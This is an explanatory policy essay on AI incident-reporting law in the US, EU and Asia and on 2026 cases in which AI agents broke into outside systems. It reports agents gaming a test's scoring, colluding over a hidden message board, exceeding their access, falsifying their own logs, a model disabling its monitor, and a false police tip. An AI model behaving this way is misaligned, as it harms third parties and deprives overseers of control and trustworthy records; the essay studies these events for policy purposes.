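Every law that requires companies to report incidents sets a reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before a company has to report it. As of December 2026, the American laws written for the most capable AI models set this threshold so high that the medical chatbot could injure 5,200 people a year without its developer having to report any of the injuries.

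### The state laws on frontier models

California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The duty falls on anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An event is a critical safety incident if it fits one of four descriptions:

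- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

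A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

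The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so other urgent dangers do not trigger it.

New York and Illinois copied the definition and shortened the deadline to 72 hours. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

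The laws also differ over when the reporting period begins. Suppose that on a Monday a developer's security team receives logs suggesting that thieves have used a stolen model to injure someone, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to agree that this happened. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the report is due on Thursday. In California, the company could argue that it did not discover the incident until the lawyers had finished. Under all three laws, the period does not begin while a company leaves its complaints unread, because it has not learned the facts.

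The reports can be very short. California and New York require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally. Neither state asks how many people were hurt, which version of the model was involved or how much people were using it, so an official could not calculate a rate of harm from the reports. The public can also submit reports, but the state offices are only required to review those from developers.

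### Secrecy, fines and whistleblowers

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will instead send its governor and legislators an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Few companies train models this large, so an office that had received two reports in a year could say little about them without identifying the companies. California and New York do not require the developer to tell the people who were harmed.

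In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. In New York, the maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, but it rises to $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for those that don't.

These fines are too small to change many decisions. In the earlier example, reporting an incident cost a company $2 million. A $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile even if the company were certain to be caught. For a repeat offender in New York, a $3 million fine would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of being caught were above two in three. Concealment can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers, which a large company probably fears more than the fine.

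Employees may report dangers and violations that their company does not. California bars frontier developers from using contracts or threats to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the frontier law itself. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who has used it.

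The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover a support worker who reads complaints about wrong doses, because she does not have that responsibility and a wrong dose is not a catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which was not written with AI in mind.

New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois's law does, according to its sponsor's announcement, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* (Illinois Senate Democrats). BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, summarises these provisions as a ban on retaliating against employees who report violations in good faith.

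Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company follows its published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore notice that a company has no working method for finding incidents, but the audit does not cover the separate section of the law on reporting them.

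### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", which covers much more. An event qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious injury to one person is enough, whether or not the system deceived anyone or escaped anyone's control.

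The duty to report depends on the kind of AI. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or some medical devices. Once a provider establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, the provider must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

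The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. That year, however, EU legislators agreed to delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until those rules take effect, the reporting duty covers few systems.

Article 55 already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

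Cybersecurity breaches appear in the code but not in the Act's definition. The European Commission has said they count, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance is not binding. A company whose agent has broken into someone else's computers can therefore argue that it has nothing to report unless the break-in led to one of the harms on the Act's list.

### General duties in the United States

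No single federal law targets frontier developers, according to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Older laws apply to AI companies as they do to other companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require a report to a regulator.

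The breach laws are unusual in giving the victim a right to be told. If a hacker steals a man's bank details from the chatbot company, the man will probably get a letter. But these laws do not require the company to write to him if the chatbot recommends a dose that damages his kidneys, even if the company finds the conversation in its logs.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about its product's safety, for example by hiding a known weakness. This gives companies a reason not to lie in their advertising, but it does not produce regular reports.

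Another federal rule is pending under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA. It will require owners of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress wanted a final rule by October 2025. CISA sent one to the White House for review a year late, and the review was still under way on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

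Congress has also considered reporting rules for AI itself. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as an attempt to evade human oversight, even if the behaviour had not hurt anyone.

### China and South Korea

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers that find illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty applies only to illegal content, and a wrong dose is not obviously illegal. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than the American and European AI laws. Operators of critical systems must report larger incidents within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four.

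South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies with the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the science ministry the results of that work. The ministry learns how a company prepares for incidents, but the act sets no deadline for reporting an individual one.

The table compares the main American and European duties.

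| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
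| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as New York | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (delayed to December 2027 or later) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authority | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office | No duty to publish |
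| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | Investors | The company's disclosure |
| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, and sometimes a regulator | Varies by state |

### Control incidents and control near-misses

The most detailed American guidance on what an AI company should report is voluntary. In October 2026, after a summer in which several companies' agents had escaped from test environments, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten recommendations for companies that train or test AI agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document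 uses "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term for AI.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set. These may define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of the agent. An incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, even if it affects no one outside the company.

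An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If a fraudster hides a command on a web page and an agent obeys it by sending him a customer's money, this is not a control incident, because the fraudster gave the instruction. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account on its own initiative, against its operator's rules, this may be a control incident, even though the customer loses the same amount. The distinction makes sense for engineers, who would fix the two problems differently, but a count of victims based on it would leave out the customer in the first case.

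An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, a technician might discover that a test environment had an open internet connection all weekend, although the agent inside never tried to use it. If the agent had broken out and done no damage, that would be a near miss in the ordinary sense, but it would count here as a control incident because control was lost.

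Like the laws discussed earlier, the document doesn't attach a probability to "reasonably foreseeable." Almost any misconfigured test could qualify, since the agencies tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit such mistakes often. The document lists severity scoring as an area for future work and recommends that each company set its own criteria and severity scores, so two companies that experienced the same events could record very different numbers of near-misses.

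The last three recommendations are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They correspond closely to notification, reporting and publication. California's law requires only a report to the government, so a developer that followed the federal advice would disclose much more than the state requires. But Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, notes that the federal document is voluntary, so a developer could also ignore it.

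Federal guidance could become binding through state law. California can let developers follow a federal rule or guidance document instead of the state's reporting section if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would violate state law. New York has a similar provision but would still receive a copy of each report, while California might never receive one.

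OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia made a broader promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. An outside auditor could find incidents that a company had overlooked or kept quiet about, depending on which records the auditor can see.

NIST is also working on who should report incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists future work that includes sharing information about incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, users and the companies that deploy a model. If a hospital adapts a model and patients are harmed, for example, someone has to decide whether the hospital or the developer should report the harm.

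### Three invented cases

These rules are easier to compare when applied to the same events. The first is the medical chatbot, with its 100 separate poisonings a week. In the second, an agent that a developer is testing gets into a small company's server, reads files that contain no personal data, and leaves without damaging anything. In the third, which affects nobody outside the developer, a model taking a routine programming test before its release switches off its monitoring software and writes a false log entry.

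| Rule | The poisonings | The break-in | The disabled monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| EU, Article 73 (once in effect) | The serious ones, if the chatbot counts as high-risk | Not reportable without one of the listed harms | Not reportable |
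| EU, Article 55 | The serious ones, if the chatbot runs on a covered model | Disputed | Not reportable |
| US securities rules | Not a cybersecurity incident | Only if a public company finds it material | Not reportable |
| State data-breach laws | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Federal key practices (voluntary) | Not a control incident | Control incident | Control incident |

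The state laws don't cover the poisonings. Each is a separate incident, so none comes near 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even if the laws counted them together, the poisonings would not qualify, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice has not helped to make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack, evaded anyone's control or done anything resembling murder or theft.

It would be a stretch to say that a developer had lost control of a chatbot because it gave a wrong answer in ordinary use. A lawyer for the patients might still try the provision on loss of control, since it requires only one injury and the statute does not define the phrase.

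If the chatbot runs on a model trained with less computing power than the legal minimum, the model's developer also has no duty to report, however many people the chatbot harms. A company that builds a medical app on somebody else's frontier model has no duty either, unless it did enough training of its own to count as a frontier developer.

Of the rules in the table, only European law covers the poisonings, because it counts serious harm to one person's health. But a developer has to report a case only if it has some reason to think its model was involved. At the invented rates used earlier, only two of each week's 100 victims tell anybody who could record the harm. If both complained to the developer and had been seriously hurt in the EU, the AI Office could expect two reports. A developer that investigated further might find more cases, but it would then have more reports to file.

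The key practices were written for events like this break-in, but the binding rules mostly don't cover it. If the files had contained customers' bank details, a state breach law could require someone, most likely the company that owned the server, to notify those customers. But that company would first have to learn of the break-in, and the developer may be the only one who knows. If the server had belonged to a power company, the CIRCIA rule might eventually apply, but only if the incident was substantial.

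Whether an event counts under the state laws can depend on why the developer ran the test. The model disabled its monitor during a routine programming test, so that event may count. If the testers had set up the same test to see whether the model would disable its monitor, the event would be exempt, however alarming the result.

There is a good reason for that exemption. A red team that tries hard to make a model deceive its developer will sometimes succeed, and a developer that had to report each success would have an incentive to test less. But the developer describes its own tests, and if it says that a broad set of them was designed to bring out deception, outsiders are unlikely to know enough to disagree. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether the behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk.

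A dangerous ability is less likely than a deception to count as a critical safety incident. If a red team gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the event doesn't count, because no one has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. California may still learn of the danger, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of such models, normally every three months. Developers write these documents themselves and describe in them what they think could go wrong.

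### The argument over narrow thresholds

Companies often object to broad reporting rules because of the work involved. Many commenters asked CISA to reduce the scope and burden of its proposed reporting rule for critical infrastructure, according to the official summary quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Similarly, the California Legislature said it limited its law to the most advanced models to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

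The reporting burden depends a good deal on what counts as one report. If the chatbot's developer had to file a separate two-hour report for each of 5,200 injuries, it would spend 10,400 hours a year on them, or the time of about five full-time employees. Filing one report a month on the dosing fault, with the number of new injuries, would take 12 days a year if each report took a day. The monthly reports would probably also be more useful to a regulator, because someone would already have recognised that the injuries had the same cause.

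Noise is a more serious problem for events involving agents. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. If companies also had to report every control near-miss, a new state office could easily spend its first year on reports of internet connections that no agent had used. Requiring some effect on an outside system would exclude most of those reports and still include the break-in.

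The California Legislature justified keeping incident reports confidential by saying that publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This concern is reasonable when a report explains how a model broke into a network. But since California already keeps the reports confidential, the concern doesn't explain why the state should receive so few of them.

The strongest objection to narrow thresholds is that they mostly require companies to report events that people would hear about anyway, such as an AI system killing 50 people in a single incident. A reporting duty is most valuable for events that only the company can see, such as a pattern of small injuries in its logs. Only two of the four descriptions in the state laws can cover an event in which nobody is hurt. One is a catastrophe that causes more than $1 billion in damage, which would be hard to hide. The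 other is a model's deception of its developer, which counts only if it shows increased catastrophic risk.

The evidence so far supports this objection. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no escape by an agent had clearly met the states' definition. Perhaps the laws are working as intended and nothing catastrophic enough to report has happened. But the same legislature found that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI, and an office that receives hardly any reports can't monitor much. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, says the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

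New York may be able to widen its rules without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in keeping with the act's purpose. Because that purpose concerns catastrophic risk, a developer could challenge a requirement to count wrong doses, but a requirement to report break-ins by agents would be easier to defend.

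California has less room to do this. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

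## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers while being trained or tested. Fischer and Presta observe that no American law clearly required the companies to report this. What the public learned, and when, therefore depended mostly on the companies, the affected organisations and the press.

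The table lists the main cases, along with two in which an Anthropic model sent false or incomplete documents to real authorities. Dashes mark missing dates.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Became public | Who revealed it | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | California said no; disputed in the EU |
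| OpenAI's agents access Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's models break into outside systems in four cybersecurity tests | — | — | — | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic | Not clearly |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | About two months before publication | — | — | September | Google, after a newspaper asked | Not clearly |
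| Meta's model hacks another company | — | — | — | August | Meta confirmed it | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's model submits 20 visa applications | 2026 | — | — | — | Anthropic told the government | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | — | — | Anthropic found it | Not clearly |

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. After assessing the four break-ins, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

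Google's case happened while an outside laboratory was testing Gemini. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to announce the largest of these incidents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal data and credentials. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible.

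OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. OpenAI's technical report gives the rest of the sequence. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

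OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, while other companies took much longer. But it would have had trouble staying silent, because the victim had already gone public, law enforcement had a report, and Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

OpenAI disclosed more about the incident over the next five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had been looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that they were taking with some of their usual safeguards switched off. A week later, it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. By then, according to Fortune (2026), AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August and disclosed in it that staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

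### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company, took no payment, and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from an internal service that the agents had turned into a message board.

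OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's first statement had said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions.

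OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that declined to take part, including one whose reasoning called the activity "clearly unethical", but gives no count of them. The investigation found that there were few. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the period it covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. They did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The public has only OpenAI's own account of why it let the tests continue after the first warnings, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions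 apart from the redactions they point out.

The investigators' results improved considerably with more time. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and started with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data to fill the gaps, and they significantly expanded and revised their report. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a less accurate report under the same two organisations' names.

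The investigators could not read that much material even in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The records were not fully reliable either. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to notice. Requiring developers to preserve their logs, as aircraft operators must preserve recordings, would not be enough if an agent can alter the log before anyone preserves it.

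### Ninety-eight days in Australia

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, sets out what happened next. OpenAI found the access in mid-August. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Earlier that month, Richard Marles,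 then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

The public learned of the access on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notice it for roughly the first 58 days, then knew about it for about 26 days before sending the email. The government had the email for another 14 days before the news came out.

Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so they could have shortened only the 26 days between OpenAI's discovery and Australia learning of the incident. If California's 15-day limit had applied, Australia would have learned of it about 11 days sooner. If New York's 72-hour limit had been in force, Australia would have learned of it about three weeks sooner. Neither limit would have shortened the eight weeks when nobody at OpenAI knew. Anthropic was similarly slow to notice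 its model's false tip to the police.

OpenAI said it waited 26 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short notice in August that a model had accessed the portal, with more information to follow, would have let the agency check its own logs while OpenAI kept investigating.

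In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), OpenAI conceded then that it had botched its handling of the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts revealed delays within the government as well.

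### One disclosure leads to another

What had happened at Hugging Face led OpenAI to go back through the records of earlier training and testing after July, and it found the Australian access from June. The search continued, and by early October OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

One victim announced an attack before it knew who was responsible, and within three months this led to the discovery of incidents at several other organisations that had noticed nothing. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one disclosure can lead to others. It also shows how much evidence can go unread in a developer's logs. OpenAI had records of the Australian access from June, but no particular reason to look for them until August.

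It is less clear whether OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to search. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. A break-in by a rival's models would be an obvious reason to check old tests, and nine days is probably enough time to find something. But the dates fit equally well with Anthropic having already begun its search.

At the Australian hearing in October, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. This is only partly reassuring, because an earlier Anthropic search had missed a transcript that recorded a break-in.

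Searching is also expensive. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day. A company that pays for a thorough search will find more incidents than a rival that doesn't, and will look more dangerous. The number of known incidents per company is therefore a poor guide to whose agents behave worst.

### Were the break-ins foreseeable?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented", and its technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own work. In this explanation, familiar conditions happened to coincide.

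None of the three was rare by July. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

The three were also connected. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among those 198 unsolved ones. An agent with an impossible task kept going, looked for other ways to get a passing score, and found the messages. Somebody who multiplied the three small probabilities would have badly underestimated the risk, for the same reason as in the example of kidney patients and long conversations.

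OpenAI's staff had also seen warnings. In late May an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the message board and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired it and told the supplier about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

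Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The two failures had different causes. The team that saw the agents' messages in May and the responders who saw them in June had the relevant facts, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Fortune (2026) had reported in early August that OpenAI discovered the messages in July and shut the operation down. According to OpenAI's later account, repairing the service wiped the messages as a side effect, and the agents soon found another way to leave them.

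Here the under-reporting happened inside a single company. Someone recorded a near miss in their notes, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would reverse the default that staff followed on 27 June.

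People outside OpenAI had seen the danger too. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. Before Hugging Face knew who was responsible, it wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry "has been forecasting".

The scale surprised people who study such incidents. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". Few forecasters would have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up and assign work, but to take precautions, a developer only needed to foresee that an agent under test might get online and break into somebody else's computers. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents get online.

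OpenAI also had a suitable precaution available, software that read its models' written reasoning and raised an alarm. It used this software on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The version available at the time would probably have done somewhat worse, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. But even a weaker version would have had several days of messages in which to detect the problem.

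The attack also suggests that testing agents one at a time can underestimate such risks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests, and about 700 of them, at most a few percent, attacked Hugging Face. One agent found a way in, others read about it, and nearly all of those that read about it joined. A developer that tested a thousand truly isolated agents might have seen no attack and concluded that the risk was small.

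The June access to the Australian portal was harder to foresee, since it came before the alert on 27 June and the outage in July. The incidents at other companies after 21 July followed the clearest warning, because by then every developer knew what had happened to OpenAI.

### Did anyone have to report?

OpenAI is based in California, which has the best-known American law on such incidents. But the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

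The law's wording makes that answer understandable. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen models and loss of control. There is no sign of damage above $1 billion. The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developer, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

This provision comes closer to applying than the others. Agents falsified entries in their own records and got around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to bring out deception. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the program that scored the test, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is not the developer. The state could reply that developers rely on such programs to find out what their models did.

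Whether the attack posed a catastrophic risk is just as arguable. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" about agents taking dangerous actions that no human had directed. But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. California's reading is defensible, but it means that the state's law on frontier AI does not cover the most serious known incident involving frontier AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

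The public learned far more from OpenAI's voluntary statements than it would have from a report to California, because the state keeps such reports confidential.

European law is less clear. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. On their reading, that leaves only the Commission's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches as a basis for reporting.

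The two positions overlap, because both pairs of authors expect some break-ins by agents to fall outside the Act. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers go further and argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind altogether.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, so nobody had to decide whether it was required to. Reporting when in doubt carries little legal risk under the Act itself, but a company that does not report can now cite several respectable arguments for its silence. The Commission could remove most of those arguments by including cybersecurity breaches in a binding rule.

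### Candour or conduct?

According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

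An executive at another AI company could conclude from this that disclosing an incident leads to lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI announced its part in the attack one day after discovering it, and within four months its home state had sued it. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate two companies, both of which had disclosed their incidents and published long accounts of them. Google, which said nothing until a newspaper contacted it, was not one of the two.

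The lawsuit, though, is about what OpenAI did before it disclosed anything. Bonta claims that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Letting a test continue after an alert, and running others without available monitoring, deserve the same scrutiny whether OpenAI disclosed them or a journalist uncovered them. If announcing an incident promptly protected a company from such claims, it could neglect its safeguards and apologise afterwards.

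The suit matters more because other legal options are also weak. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is hard to identify that person when an agent acted without instructions. Without cases like California's, a developer whose agents broke into other companies might face few legal consequences.

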